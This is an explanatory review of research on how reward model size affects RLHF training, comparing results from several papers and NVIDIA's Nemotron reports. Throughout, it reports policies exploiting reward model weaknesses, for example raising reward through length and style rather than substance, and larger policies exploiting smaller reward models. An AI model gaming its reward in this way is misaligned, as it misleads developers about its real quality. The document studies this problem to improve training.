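L is the share of test problems that the policy gets wrong, X is the amount of training data or compute, and N is the policy's size. E(N) sets the starting error level for each size. The coefficient k determines how quickly errors fall as X grows. If k is 0.1, ten times as much data removes about 21% of the errors. As the policy grows, k rises toward a limit, K, and the increase slows noticeably beyond 32B. The same formula fit Llama 3 models from 1B to 70B.

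Larger policies therefore learned more efficiently from a correct reward, but they can still gain fewer points. In a hypothetical example, a small policy gets 60% of problems wrong, with k at 0.1, and a large one gets 30% wrong, with k at 0.15. Ten times as much data improves the small policy by about 12 points and the large one by about 9, although the large one removes a greater share of its errors.

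In the GLM experiments, by contrast, the larger policy seems to have removed a smaller share. This makes headroom less convincing as the only cause, and reward model errors may also contribute. It still doesn't support the claim that the reward model was too small, because increasing it from 32B to 200B didn't stop the decline. Errors that remain after such an increase may come from the reward model's training data. The comparison is also weak, since Tan and colleagues trained only on mathematics, with policies no larger than 72B.

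### Why training on more prompts stopped helping

The 2024 team collected more than 200,000 prompts to see whether longer training would keep improving the policy. Scores on most reasoning tests soon flattened while the reward kept rising.

These curves can't show whether a larger reward model delays the plateau, because each one averages several runs with different reward model sizes and numbers of samples. If runs with the 9B reward model stopped improving halfway through training and runs with the 32B one improved until the end, the average would rise quickly and then slowly, much like the published curves. The experiment does give evidence that a larger reward model raises the policy's scores.

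Accuracy can also flatten when the reward is always correct, so the flattening isn't strong evidence against the reward model either. Under the formula from Tan and colleagues, each tenfold increase in data removes the same share of errors, so accuracy rises steeply over the first training steps and then levels off.

The rising reward is more suspicious, since it suggests that the policy was scoring higher on the reward model without getting better at the tests. Part of the rise may be harmless, because the training data included a lot of chat, where the reward could increase without affecting mathematics or programming scores.

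### Best-of-N gains and training gains

The same reward models improved results much more when they selected responses than when they trained the policy. Hou and colleagues compared best-of-N sampling with PPO on the four reasoning tests, using the same number of samples for each. Both methods did better with the larger reward model, but PPO improved much less. Training a 13B policy with a 70B reward model also brought little improvement, so the small gains from training aren't unique to the GLM models.

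The team concludes that there is room to improve how the policy learns, which counts against reward model size as the main limit.

However, we shouldn't expect a trained policy to match best-of-N, which gets N attempts at every test question while the policy gets one. If a policy solves a problem in 10% of its attempts, 16 attempts will include at least one correct answer about 81% of the time, and the reward model only has to give it the highest score. Training has to make the correct answer the policy's most likely one by training on other problems. Part of the gap would remain even with a perfect reward model and a perfect training algorithm.

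Best-of-N also tests the reward model on responses from a policy that hasn't yet been trained with RL, and the reward model may become less accurate as the policy changes. To test the reward models on unfamiliar responses, the team used them to choose among answers from Llama3-8B-Instruct, a model from outside the GLM family. Results still generally improved with reward model size. On some GPQA and LiveCodeBench runs, though, drawing more samples lowered the score, which can happen when a reward model scores poor responses too highly and so selects them.

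The team found one hint that larger reward models handle unfamiliar material better. They also trained process reward models, which score each step of a solution, with step labels only for mathematics. On GPQA, which these labels didn't cover, the 9B process reward model nearly made results worse, while the 32B one performed about as well as an ordinary reward model. On LiveCodeBench, which they also didn't cover, the order was reversed, and the 9B process reward model beat the ordinary 9B one.

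More varied training data improved the reward models too. Hou and colleagues used up to 11,000 mathematics questions with up to 40 solutions each, and found that adding questions raised best-of-N scores more than adding solutions to the same questions. The scores rose almost linearly with the number of questions, so better data could still improve these reward models without making them larger.

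## A 70B reward model that barely improved a 13B policy

Hou and colleagues got modest gains from a reward model about three and a half times as large. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared 13B and 70B reward models, a bigger jump, by training the same 13B policy with each, and found an equally small average benefit. The best 70B reward model was clearly better at picking good responses, but the policy trained with it scored only 0.6 points higher, and most of that gain came from one mathematics test.

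### Four reward models for one policy

The policy was Tülu 2 13B, an openly available model that the Allen Institute for AI built from Meta's Llama 2 by supervised fine-tuning. The reward models started from the 13B and 70B versions of Tülu 2. The team trained each size on two sets of preference data. UltraFeedback has about 61,000 pairs labeled by GPT-4. The "Mix" has about 260,000 pairs and combines UltraFeedback with five other datasets, including human judgments, votes from the Stack Exchange forums and graded math solutions.

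The team first tested the reward models without training a policy. One test was *RewardBench* (2024), a collection of prompts on chat, reasoning and safety, each with a chosen and a rejected response. Its score measures static accuracy, or how often a reward model prefers the better response in a fixed test set. The other test was best-of-16 sampling from the SFT model. The team then ran PPO on UltraFeedback's prompts and evaluated the policy on 11 benchmarks. The table lists GSM8K and AlpacaEval 2 separately. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often GPT-4 prefers the policy's answers to another model's.

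| Reward model | RewardBench | Best-of-16 average | GSM8K after PPO | AlpacaEval 2 after PPO | Average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | – | about 51 | 46.0 | 5.0 | 56.8 |
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 56.9 | 53.0 | 26.1 | 62.2 |
| 13B, Mix | 79.8 | 58.3 | 51.0 | 25.7 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 61.1 | 58.0 | 26.7 | 62.8 |
| 70B, Mix | 73.9 | 60.6 | 51.5 | 31.6 | 61.8 |

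(The best-of-16 average covers fewer benchmarks than the last column, so the two aren't directly comparable.)

With UltraFeedback data, the larger reward model raised the gain from best-of-16 sampling from 5.8 points to 10.3. After PPO, its advantage was 5 points on GSM8K and very little elsewhere. GSM8K is one of two tests in one of six equally weighted categories, so those 5 points contribute about 0.4 of the overall average's gain, which is about 0.5 before rounding.

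Even that half point is uncertain. In a separate comparison of batch sizes, the same setup with the 13B reward model averaged 61.7, not 62.2. If that difference is ordinary variation between runs, it is about as large as the whole effect of the 70B reward model. But a larger reward model also helped a Llama 3 policy with 8B parameters, which averaged 64.9 with an 8B reward model and 65.8 with a 70B one. The larger model raised its scores by 3.8 points in reasoning and 3.2 in truthfulness, and lowered them by about a point each in factuality and coding. A small real benefit seems more likely than none.

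RewardBench scores predicted these results poorly. The 13B Mix model had the highest RewardBench score but produced the policy with the lowest average. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) also reports that, among top reward models, RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the quality of the policies they trained. Raychev and colleagues likewise found that some judges with higher static accuracy trained worse policies.

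The Mix helped the 13B reward model on RewardBench far more than the 70B one, which got worse at the reasoning questions. Ivison and colleagues suspect that the 70B model, with its greater capacity, fit more of the noise in the Stack Exchange data. Hou and colleagues made the same guess about chat data, but neither team tested it directly.

### A longer run without a much higher peak

The team set the KL penalty coefficient to 0.05 for the 13B reward models and 0.0325 for the 70B ones, because the larger models benefited from a weaker penalty. With the 13B UltraFeedback reward model, the policy's average score dropped sharply as the penalty shrank.

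This fits OpenAI's finding that a larger reward model lets the policy move further before quality falls. Here, moving further improved quality only a little. The larger reward model may still be easier to use, since the choice of penalty matters less. But the best penalty also depends on the spread of a reward model's scores, so robustness may not explain the whole difference.

Overoptimization still occurred with a reward model more than five times the policy's size. When the team extended the best run to three passes over the prompts, AlpacaEval 2 scores kept improving, but GSM8K scores peaked after one pass and scores on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, peaked after about half a pass. A developer who watched only AlpacaEval 2 would have kept training while other abilities got worse.

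### Why better selection didn't carry over to training

How much of the 70B UltraFeedback model's advantage over the 13B one remained after PPO varied a lot by task. On GSM8K, it led by 6.5 points in best-of-16 sampling and still led by 5 points after PPO. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, it was much better at selecting good answers, leading by 9.9 points in best-of-16 sampling, but the policy didn't learn to produce them. The published averages imply that PPO with the 70B model scored about 49.8, barely above the SFT model's 49.5, while PPO with the 13B model scored about 51.0.

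The training prompts may partly explain this result. Best-of-16 sampling applies the reward model to the test questions, while PPO applied it to UltraFeedback's general prompts. When the team trained on prompts from GSM8K's training set, both 70B reward models produced large gains, and the best policy reached 62%. The 13B UltraFeedback reward model did worse on any prompts other than UltraFeedback's. So the larger reward models seem to work better on unfamiliar prompts, which is an advantage if the developer is targeting a particular task.

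Adding mathematics and coding prompts to the general set lowered both policies' averages. The 13B policy's average fell from 62.8 to 62.4 with the 70B UltraFeedback reward model. The Llama 3 policy's average fell from 65.8 to 58.9, mostly because its reasoning score fell sharply.

Lambert, who worked on the paper, writes more bluntly in Interconnects' *RLHF roundup* that the bigger reward model "increased some benchmarks but not others, and not reliably". The team had repeatedly heard that it would pass better knowledge on to the policy. Increasing the reward model's size helped less than better preference data, which had added 2.9 points, or the switch from DPO to PPO, which had added another 1.2.

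Lambert also mentions private claims that PPO beats DPO by well over 5 points, and colleagues who consider the open-source tools for large-scale RLHF mostly broken. If they are right, a lab with better software might gain more from a 70B reward model. This is hearsay, but it's a reason not to treat 0.6 points as the most a larger reward model can add.

### Better reward models of the same size

The 70B result may be weak evidence about the effect of size if a better reward model can fail to produce a better policy even when size is fixed. In *It Takes Two*, Lu, Shen and colleagues (2024) built ten policies and ten reward models from the same 7B Llama 2 model. They varied quality by changing the amount of training data, using up to 10,000 example responses for the policies and up to 100,000 preference pairs for the reward models. They then ran PPO on every combination, using questions from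 Stack Exchange, and had GPT-4 rate the answers.

Better reward models and better starting policies both helped, but only up to a certain quality. Each run lasted only 200 PPO steps, however, and the OpenAI curves show that two reward models can give similar results early in training and quite different ones later. With longer runs, improvements beyond that quality might still have helped.

To find the cause, the team took answers to 1,000 questions from two of the policies and asked people which answer was better. The best reward model disagreed with their choices in roughly 40% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. It did reasonably well on its usual test set, but that set contained answers from the forum, whereas in PPO the reward model has to judge the policy's own answers.

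Larger models didn't fix this. The team repeated the analysis with Llama 2 at three sizes:

| Size | Reward model accuracy on its test set | Agreement with people on policies' answers |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | 66.1% | 60.5% |
| 13B | 66.9% | 60.7% |
| 70B | 67.6% | 60.4% |

(The paper lists the accuracy figures under the policy's performance, but the policy's ratings only go up to 10, so the column labels are probably swapped.)

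This is the paper's most direct evidence against the idea that increasing model size would solve the problem. It isn't conclusive, because the team scaled the base model of both the policy and the reward model, and stronger policies may write answers that are harder to compare. Human judges also sometimes disagree, so the highest possible agreement is probably well below 100%.

Lu and colleagues then looked for the prompts where the reward model does the most damage. Their measure, called SEAM, is the following sum over poor responses that the reward model overrates:

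sum of (probability that the policy writes the response) × (amount by which the reward model overrates it)

A reward model's error therefore doesn't matter if it is on a response that the policy never writes. In the most successful version, GPT-4 wrote 30 deliberately worse answers to each question, and the team checked which ones the reward model preferred to the correct answer. Removing the worst 20% of prompts improved RLHF results by 4.5%, while removing a random 20% made no significant difference. Developers can filter prompts this way without a larger reward model.

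### Accurate rankings with tiny score gaps

Even perfect rankings of the policy's own responses may not be enough if reward variance is low, as Razin and colleagues proved. For one prompt, this variance equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two responses drawn from the policy:

reward variance = ½ · average of ( r(response 1) − r(response 2) )²

Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher. Policy gradient methods, the family that includes PPO and GRPO, also use the size of the difference. If all likely responses get almost the same score, shifting probability from one to another barely changes the average reward. The objective is then nearly flat, so its gradient is small and the policy improves slowly. Razin and colleagues also prove that the gradient can't grow quickly, because the higher derivatives shrink with it.

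For example, a policy might give four responses, A to D, a 25% chance each. Their true quality scores are 4, 3, 2 and 1, so the average is 2.5. One reward model ranks all four correctly but scores them almost the same, while another spreads its scores widely but ranks C above B.

| Response | True quality | Narrow scores | Wide scores | Narrow, standardized | Wide, standardized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
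| A | 4 | 0.03 | 3 | 1.34 | 1.34 |
| B | 3 | 0.01 | −1 | 0.45 | −0.45 |
| C | 2 | −0.01 | 1 | −0.45 | 0.45 |
| D | 1 | −0.03 | −3 | −1.34 | −1.34 |

The narrow reward model gets all six pairs right, and the wide one gets five. Their reward variances are 0.0005 and 5. In the simplest kind of policy, each response has its own adjustable number, called a logit, that sets its probability. One training step changes each logit by:

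learning rate × probability × (score − average score)

With a learning rate of 1, one step raises average quality from 2.5 to 2.98 under the wide reward model and to 2.506 under the narrow one. The wide model is less accurate but produces nearly 80 times the improvement.

Best-of-N sampling would give the opposite result. It uses only the ranking, so it always picks the best response in the sample with the narrow reward model, but picks the wrong one with the wide model whenever B and C are the best two. A reward model can therefore be excellent for best-of-N and poor for PPO, as Ivison and colleagues saw with their 70B model. We don't know whether low variance was the cause in their case.

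Razin and colleagues show that accuracy and variance can diverge in practice. They trained a 2.8B policy with reward models whose variance ranged from 0.11 to 0.63, after putting all scores on a common scale. The rise in gold reward after one epoch had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.40 with accuracy. The gold reward itself had a variance of only 0.26, and in the first epochs the policy improved faster when trained on a proxy than on the gold reward. The proxy's advantage didn't last, because the policy's gold reward levelled off sooner under the proxy and could fall with longer training.

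A larger reward model that matches the true reward more closely could also reproduce its smaller score gaps. That would make it better for selecting responses but slower for training a policy, though this is a guess. The link between variance and results also isn't always strong. In a version of the experiment where the trained reward models had similar variances, the correlation between variance and gold reward was only 0.26.

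### What GRPO's normalization changes

GRPO standardizes the scores within each group, as in the last two columns of the example. This gives the narrow scores the same spread as the wide ones. One step then raises average quality to 2.78 under the narrow reward model, which is more accurate, and to 2.72 under the wide one.

How widely the theory applies depends partly on how the training algorithm scales rewards. Razin and colleagues made their perfectly accurate, low-variance reward model by dividing the scores by 1,000 on half of the prompts. They trained with RLOO, which compares each response's reward with those of other responses to the same prompt but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. GRPO does, so it would have undone most of the reduction. Ivison and colleagues' version of PPO standardizes across a whole batch, which corrects the overall scale but not unusually small score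 gaps on a particular prompt.

Standardization can also amplify errors, though. Suppose each narrow score contained a random error with a standard deviation of 0.03. B and C would then swap places about a third of the time, and GRPO would give the wrong order as much weight as a real difference. The same error in the wide scores would hardly matter. Razin and colleagues warn that scaling up the rewards can amplify noise in the gradient, and doing so didn't change their results in preliminary tests.

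GRPO also can't help if none of the responses in a group stand out. If the reward model gives equal scores to everything except one excellent response, and the policy writes that response 0.1% of the time, only 1.6% of groups of 16 will include it. In the other groups, every score is the same, so GRPO has no differences to standardize. A larger reward model wouldn't help unless it could also distinguish among the ordinary responses.

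### The best reward model depends on the policy

Razin and colleagues proved that different policies can need different reward models. To test this in practice, they paired four public reward models with each of six policies. The table shows the rise in gold reward after training with RLOO.

| Policy | 2B GRM (Gemma) | 3B GRM (Llama) | 8B Tulu (Llama) | 2B RM-Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.176 | 0.148 | 0.173 | 0.108 |
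| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.280 | 0.278 | 0.320 | 0.274 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.105 | 0.124 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.140 | 0.167 | 0.131 | 0.094 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.248 | 0.272 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.096 | 0.099 | 0.091 | 0.094 |

The 8B reward model ranked the most pairs correctly on UltraFeedback's responses, but it was clearly the best for only one policy. The 3B model did better with all three of the larger policies, though only narrowly with the last. These reward models differ in family and training data as well as size, so the table can't isolate the effect of size. It shows that other differences can easily outweigh the effect of size.

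With GRPO, the 8B reward model no longer led on Llama-3.2-1B, where the results for all four reward models were within the margin of error. The team sampled two responses per prompt, and standardizing two unequal scores always gives the same pair of numbers, one positive and one negative, so the size of the gap between the scores has no effect. Accuracy didn't decide the outcome either, since the 2B RM-Gemma model did just as well as the 8B model despite ranking 67.6% of this policy's response pairs correctly, against 73.7% for the 8B model.

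A reward model may match a policy well partly because both descend from the same model. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) introduced *RewardBench 2*, a harder successor to RewardBench in which a reward model usually has to pick the one good response out of four. They then used 17 reward models to train Tülu 3 8B SFT with PPO. Before this training, the policy averaged 54.1 across nine tasks, and a version trained with DPO averaged 60.3.

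Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all brought the policy to about the DPO level. Some of the highest-scoring reward models did much worse and often didn't improve the policy at all. These had started from a different model than the policy, such as Llama 3.1 Instruct. Tülu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct are closely related, since both come from the Llama 3.1 base model and use the same tokenizer (which splits text into units). Changing the KL penalty didn't close the gap. A reward model whose preference data had different prompts from those used in PPO also did worse.

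Best-of-16 sampling did not have this problem. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with best-of-16 results. Malik and colleagues conclude that developers should apply a top reward model's recipe to their own starting model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

This complicates every comparison of reward model sizes. A reward model the same size as the policy can start from the same SFT model, but a larger one can't. If being closely related to the policy helps, the larger reward model has a disadvantage that could hide some of the benefit of its size. Ivison and colleagues limited this problem by using the 13B and 70B versions of one model family. A close relationship can't be essential, though, because in the table above Pythia policies improved with reward models from the Gemma and Llama families.

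The saturation in *RewardBench 2* also suggests why reward model size might make little difference to PPO. The two reward models that Malik and colleagues built on Llama 3.1 Instruct and released scored 76.1 at 70B and 72.8 at 8B. If a difference of almost 19 points has no visible effect on the policy, a difference of about 3 probably won't either. This evidence comes from an 8B policy with a particular set of prompts and tests, and a policy with more headroom might respond differently.

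### The accuracy paradox

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) make a stronger claim in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, that the most accurate reward models can train worse policies than moderately accurate ones. They trained three sizes of T5, an older Google language model, to write long answers to factual questions. Separate reward models scored relevance, factuality and completeness. All used the Longformer-base architecture, and the team varied their accuracy by stopping training at different points. The factuality reward models ranged from 64% to 77% accuracy.

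Policies of all three sizes did best with reward models of intermediate accuracy. Chen and colleagues suggest that the most accurate reward models cause overfitting. Reward variance is another possible explanation, but the evidence for it is mixed. With the smallest policy, the most successful reward model gave more variable rewards than the most accurate one for relevance and completeness, but less variable rewards for factuality. Those figures also describe variation during training rather than variation among responses to one prompt.

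The result is fairly weak. The team scored the policies with three other reward models, which were 69.6%, 77.8% and 70.9% accurate, hardly better than the most accurate reward models in the experiment. They also looked for the best result among many combinations of reward model and training length. With scoring this unreliable, a reward model from the middle of the range could appear best by chance.

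The experiment provides even less evidence about reward model size. Chen and colleagues made reward models less accurate only by stopping training early. Using a smaller network also lowers accuracy, but it may lead to different mistakes. They list reward model size as a question for future work.

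## NVIDIA's 2025 comparison of reward models from 7B to 72B

In December 2025, NVIDIA published a direct test of whether small reward models push a policy toward style instead of substance. *Nemotron-Cascade* describes how NVIDIA built 8B and 14B reasoning models through a series of reinforcement learning stages, beginning with RLHF. While developing the RLHF stage, NVIDIA trained reward models with 7B, 14B, 32B and 72B parameters and used each to train the same 7B policy, AceReason-Nemotron-1.0-7B. That policy had already been trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics and code.

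### Four reward models from one family

All four reward models were trained from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Instruct models with the usual pairwise loss. The training data was 82,000 preference pairs, about 46,000 of them from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, two public datasets of human judgments.

The team generated the remaining pairs itself, using a stronger model for the rejected response than for the chosen one. A language model first rewrote each prompt to ask for something slightly different. The stronger model then answered the rewritten prompt, and the weaker model answered the original. If the original prompt asked how to freeze bread, the rejected response might be an excellent explanation of how to freeze dough, which a reward model that relies on polish would wrongly score higher.

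The table shows the percentage of RewardBench pairs that each reward model ranked correctly. Chat Hard is the benchmark's set of tricky chat questions.

| Reward model | Overall | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 92.0 | 85.1 | 90.5 | 95.6 |
| 14B | 93.2 | 87.7 | 91.6 | 96.6 |
| 32B | 93.6 | 89.0 | 91.8 | 97.1 |
| 72B | 95.2 | 89.7 | 93.9 | 98.4 |

The 72B model makes about 40% fewer errors than the 7B one, but the choice of starting model can matter more than size. A 14B reward model built on the newer Qwen3 scored 91.7 with reasoning mode off, slightly below the 7B model in the table, and 46.4 with it on, which is worse than guessing. The team suspects that Qwen3's training focused on mathematics and code at the expense of human preferences.

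Extra preference data didn't help the 72B model either. A version that started from WorldPM, with its 15 million additional examples, led early in training but finished at 94.1.

### Longer answers and style control

The team measured the trained policies mainly with ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from real users. A language model judges the policy's answer to each prompt against a baseline model's answer, and the score is roughly the policy's win rate. Such judges tend to favor long and heavily formatted answers, so a policy can raise its score without giving better information.

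Style control is a statistical correction for this. It adds a term for style to the Bradley-Terry model:

chance of winning = σ( quality gap + γ · style gap )

The style gap measures differences in features such as length and formatting, and γ is fitted to the judge's verdicts. The corrected score leaves out the style term. Suppose a policy wins 60% of its comparisons, which corresponds to a total of 0.41 inside the brackets. If style accounts for 0.30 of that, the corrected win rate is 53%. The correction is imperfect, since an answer may be longer because it contains more useful information.

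The policy trained with the 72B reward model had the highest style-controlled score. The policy trained with the 7B reward model scored substantially higher without style control than with it, so much of its apparent quality came from style. The training curves also show that this policy raised its reward by writing longer responses, while response length stayed much more stable under the 72B reward model.

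This is good evidence that a larger reward model depends less on crude features such as length. Rafailov and colleagues had found the same tendency in DPO. NVIDIA's result extends that finding to separate reward models and shows the effect on the policy's answers.

However, the comparison may exaggerate the 7B model's weakness. The team used one recipe for all four reward models, with no KL penalty and none of the stabilizing techniques that it later found useful for the 7B model. Ivison and colleagues, by contrast, chose a separate KL penalty for each reward model size. A developer limited to a 7B reward model would presumably tune the recipe for it.

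The choice of prompts, however, probably helped the smaller reward models. The team took its RLHF prompts from the preference data used to train the reward models, because unfamiliar prompts often made RLHF training unstable. As a result, only the responses were new to the reward models.

### Effects on mathematics, code and instructions

On AIME25, the 2025 edition of the AIME mathematics competition, the policy trained with the 72B reward model scored about 3% higher than the one trained with the 7B model. On code benchmarks, the choice of reward model changed scores by less than 1%.

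The gain in mathematics probably arises because good general feedback makes a policy's reasoning less repetitive, so it finishes more problems within its length limit. The gain can't come from the reward model recognizing correct solutions, since the team had removed mathematics and programming prompts from RLHF. NVIDIA's final 8B model improved in this way after RLHF with the 72B reward model. Its AIME25 score rose from 72.8 to 75.0, and its score on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench v6 rose from 56.7 to 67.2.

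A 3% difference is still small, because AIME25 has only 30 problems and 3% of them is less than one problem. In NVIDIA's stability experiments, the same policy and the same 7B reward model gave AIME25 scores from 51.2 to 53.2, depending on the training settings. The 72B model's advantage is only slightly larger than that range.

The 72B reward model, nine times the size of the 8B policy, did not prevent a large drop in instruction following during RLHF. The policy's score on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions, fell from 70.8 to 50.1. The team attributes this mainly to training prompts that resembled the test prompts, and adds that the reward model favored qualities that conflict with strict instructions. For example, it might prefer a fuller answer that breaks a word limit. A later training stage with automatic checks raised the score above 70.8.

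### How the team stabilized training with the 7B reward model

Training also tended to collapse with the 7B reward model. The team tried several techniques to delay the collapse, using the same AceReason policy. The table shows the best checkpoint from each run before it collapsed.

| Setup | Best step | ArenaHard | ArenaHard, style-controlled | AIME25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, token-level loss | 350 | 46.63 | 43.05 | 52.55 |
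| KL penalty, sequence-level loss | 550 | 48.71 | 46.60 | 53.23 |
| KL penalty, sequence-level loss, reward shaping | 950 | 50.78 | 45.76 | 51.20 |

The team recommends adding a KL penalty when training collapses early, but all three runs used the same penalty coefficient of 0.001, so the table doesn't show how much the penalty helped.

Switching to a sequence-level loss moved the best checkpoint from step 350 to step 550. GRPO gives every token in a response the same credit or blame, based on the response's standardized score. A token-level loss averages over all the tokens in a batch, so a response of 1,000 tokens has four times the influence of one with 250. A sequence-level loss averages within each response first, so the two count equally.

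This matters if the reward model overrates long answers. Under the token-level loss, those answers get undeserved credit and extra weight, so the policy drifts toward writing longer ones. The sequence-level loss removes the extra weight, but it also weakens the penalty on long answers that score badly. In NVIDIA's experience, switching to the sequence-level loss still reduced the growth in response length when a run was close to collapse.

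Reward shaping moved the best checkpoint to step 950. A reward model trained with the pairwise loss can give arbitrarily high or low scores, and a single extreme score can dominate an update. To limit this, the team standardized the scores within each group of responses and then applied tanh, which maps any number to between −1 and 1.

Suppose seven of eight responses score 0 and the last scores 10 by mistake. After standardization, the outlier is at 2.65 and the others are at −0.38. After tanh, they are at 0.99 and −0.36, so the outlier's pull on the policy is less than half as strong. (This assumes that GRPO doesn't standardize the shaped rewards again. If it did, it would restore the original values in this example, and NVIDIA doesn't specify which version it used.)

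### Longer training without clearly better answers

The run with reward shaping lasted much longer, but it's doubtful that the policy's answers improved. Its ordinary ArenaHard score was 2.07 points higher than that of the run that peaked at step 550, but its style-controlled score was 0.84 points lower. The gap between the two scores grew from 2.1 points to 5.0, which suggests that the policy had mostly learned a style that raised the judge's scores. The AIME25 score also fell by 2 points.

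The evidence is stronger that the sequence-level loss helped. It raised the style-controlled score by 3.55 points, more than it raised the ordinary score, and the AIME25 score rose slightly.

None of these differences is large for a 500-prompt test, where a score near 50% has a standard error of about 2 points. The error on a difference is probably smaller than this implies, because the policies answered the same prompts. The results also come from separate runs, so reward shaping itself, rather than the additional steps, could have caused the decline in the style-controlled score. Either way, the number of stable steps is a poor measure of how much a reward model can improve a policy.

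With the 72B reward model, the team found the techniques unnecessary. It trained its 8B policy with all of them and with none of them:

| Setup | Best step | ArenaHard | ArenaHard, style-controlled | AIME25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, sequence-level loss, reward shaping | 500 | 90.03 | 89.11 | 73.80 |
| No KL penalty, token-level loss, no shaping | 600 | 91.04 | 89.37 | 75.03 |

The simpler setup did slightly better on most tests. Its 600 steps aren't directly comparable with the 350 reached with the 7B reward model, because the policies were different. The 8B policy was a newer model that already scored 70.0 on ArenaHard before RLHF, and it might have trained stably under a 7B reward model too. A controlled test would train the same policy with each combination of setup and reward model.

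The earlier size comparison partly fills this gap because it used the AceReason policy for every reward model, and response length was still much more stable under the 72B one. So the larger reward model probably makes training more stable, although these experiments can't show how many more useful steps it allows. Better training techniques can also extend useful training with a small reward model, since the 7B run with all of them reached its best checkpoint later than either 72B run.

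### NVIDIA's later reward models

NVIDIA soon moved away from the 72B reward model. Its later reports describe generative reward models, which write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Most of the models involved are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token, so the table gives total parameters with active parameters in brackets.

| Report | Policy | Reward model | Reward model size ÷ policy size |
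|---|---|---|---|
| *Nemotron-Cascade*, December 2025 | 8B and 14B | 72B, numerical score | 9 and 5 |
| *Nemotron 3 Nano*, December 2025 | 30B (3B) | 235B (22B), generative | 8 |
| *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, March 2026 | 30B (3B) | 235B (22B), generative | 8 |
| *Nemotron 3 Super*, April 2026 | 120B (12B) | 235B (22B), generative | 2 |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, June 2026 | 550B (55B) | 550B (55B), generative | 1 |
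| *Nemotron 3.5 Super*, October 2026 | 120B (12B) | 550B (55B), generative | 5 |

*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) explains NVIDIA's choice of a generative reward model by saying that such models handle unfamiliar responses better than Bradley-Terry models do, which makes them harder to exploit. NVIDIA used GRPO to train a 235B-parameter Qwen3 model to compare two candidate responses to a conversation. The model describes their strengths and weaknesses, rates each from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, and gives a ranking from 1 to 6. The further these numbers are from the human ones, the lower its training reward. Qwen3 had been a poor starting point for the 14B numerical reward model, so how well a model judges responses seems to depend on the form of its output as well as on its size.

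Responses still got longer with this much larger reward model. Most of the growth was in the policy's reasoning, which the reward model didn't see, so NVIDIA doesn't regard it as exploitation of the reward model. The policy was apparently thinking longer to produce better answers, on prompts that rarely needed it. Longer responses alone are therefore weak evidence of overoptimization. The evidence is stronger for the 7B reward model because its policy also did much worse once style was controlled for.

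To limit the growth, NVIDIA added a small bonus for responses shorter than others in the same group and a penalty for longer ones. In a group with reasoning lengths of 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens, the adjustments would be +0.25, 0 and −0.25 points. The shortest response could earn a further bonus only if its quality score was near the top of the group. Verbosity fell by 30% during training with no loss of accuracy.

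Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, used the same 235B reward model and length controls for a 30B successor to the 8B and 14B Nemotron-Cascade models. RLHF had a negligible effect on instruction following, whereas scores had fallen by about 20 points with the 72B reward model. The improvement may not be due to the reward model alone, because Yang and colleagues also shortened RLHF from about 800 steps to about 30 and added a KL penalty. Both changes limit how far the policy moves during training, so it has less opportunity to lose other skills.

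For the 120B policy in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA again built the reward model from a 235B model. It trained the reward model to apply written principles, which let developers steer the policy's behavior in areas such as safety.

NVIDIA changed its approach for its 550B policy. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that larger and more capable policies increasingly exploit weaknesses in the reward model, particularly if the reward model is smaller or less capable. Written reasoning reduced the problem, but substantial failures remained, so NVIDIA built a new reward model from the 550B model itself and trained it on more data.

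NVIDIA's claim is the most direct support so far for the idea that a more capable policy needs a more capable reward model. It conflicts with OpenAI's early finding that a larger policy didn't overoptimize any sooner. Both could be right, since OpenAI's policies were too weak to seek out a reward model's errors and NVIDIA's may not be. But NVIDIA gives no measurements for its claim, and it increased the reward model's size and training data together, so outsiders can't tell which change helped.

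The newest report, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), describes RLHF for another 120B policy, using a variant of the 550B reward model. NVIDIA penalized long reasoning when training this variant, so that it would use fewer tokens and speed up RLHF. NVIDIA had used a 235B reward model for its previous 120B policy, and it reports no comparison between the two reward models.

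## A 2026 sweep of judge size and policy size

Raychev and colleagues published a sweep in October 2026 that, unlike NVIDIA's later reports, varies judge size and policy size one at a time. The judges have between 0.6B and 14B parameters, and the policies have between 0.6B and 8B. All are Qwen3 models, so the effect of size is not mixed with that of model family, as it is in many comparisons. The policies learned to write short stories.

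### Training the judges and the policies

Stories have no answer key, so the gold reward again comes from a model, which is trained on human votes. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) pairs stories that Reddit users wrote for the same prompt and counts the one with more votes as better. It uses only pairs where the winner was posted later, so that older stories don't win just by being online longer. It also balances the pairs so that longer stories don't win more often.

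Raychev and colleagues fine-tuned a 32B model on 21,000 of these pairs. The resulting gold judge matches the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They then used it to label about 21,800 pairs of human stories and trained the smaller judges on those labels.

The team trained two judges of each size. The Answer-Only judge reads two stories and outputs A or B. The team trained it with supervised fine-tuning on the gold labels. The Thinking judge writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The team trained it with GRPO, rewarding correct verdicts without checking the reasoning. Because the two types differ in training method as well as format, the reasoning alone may not explain a difference in their results.

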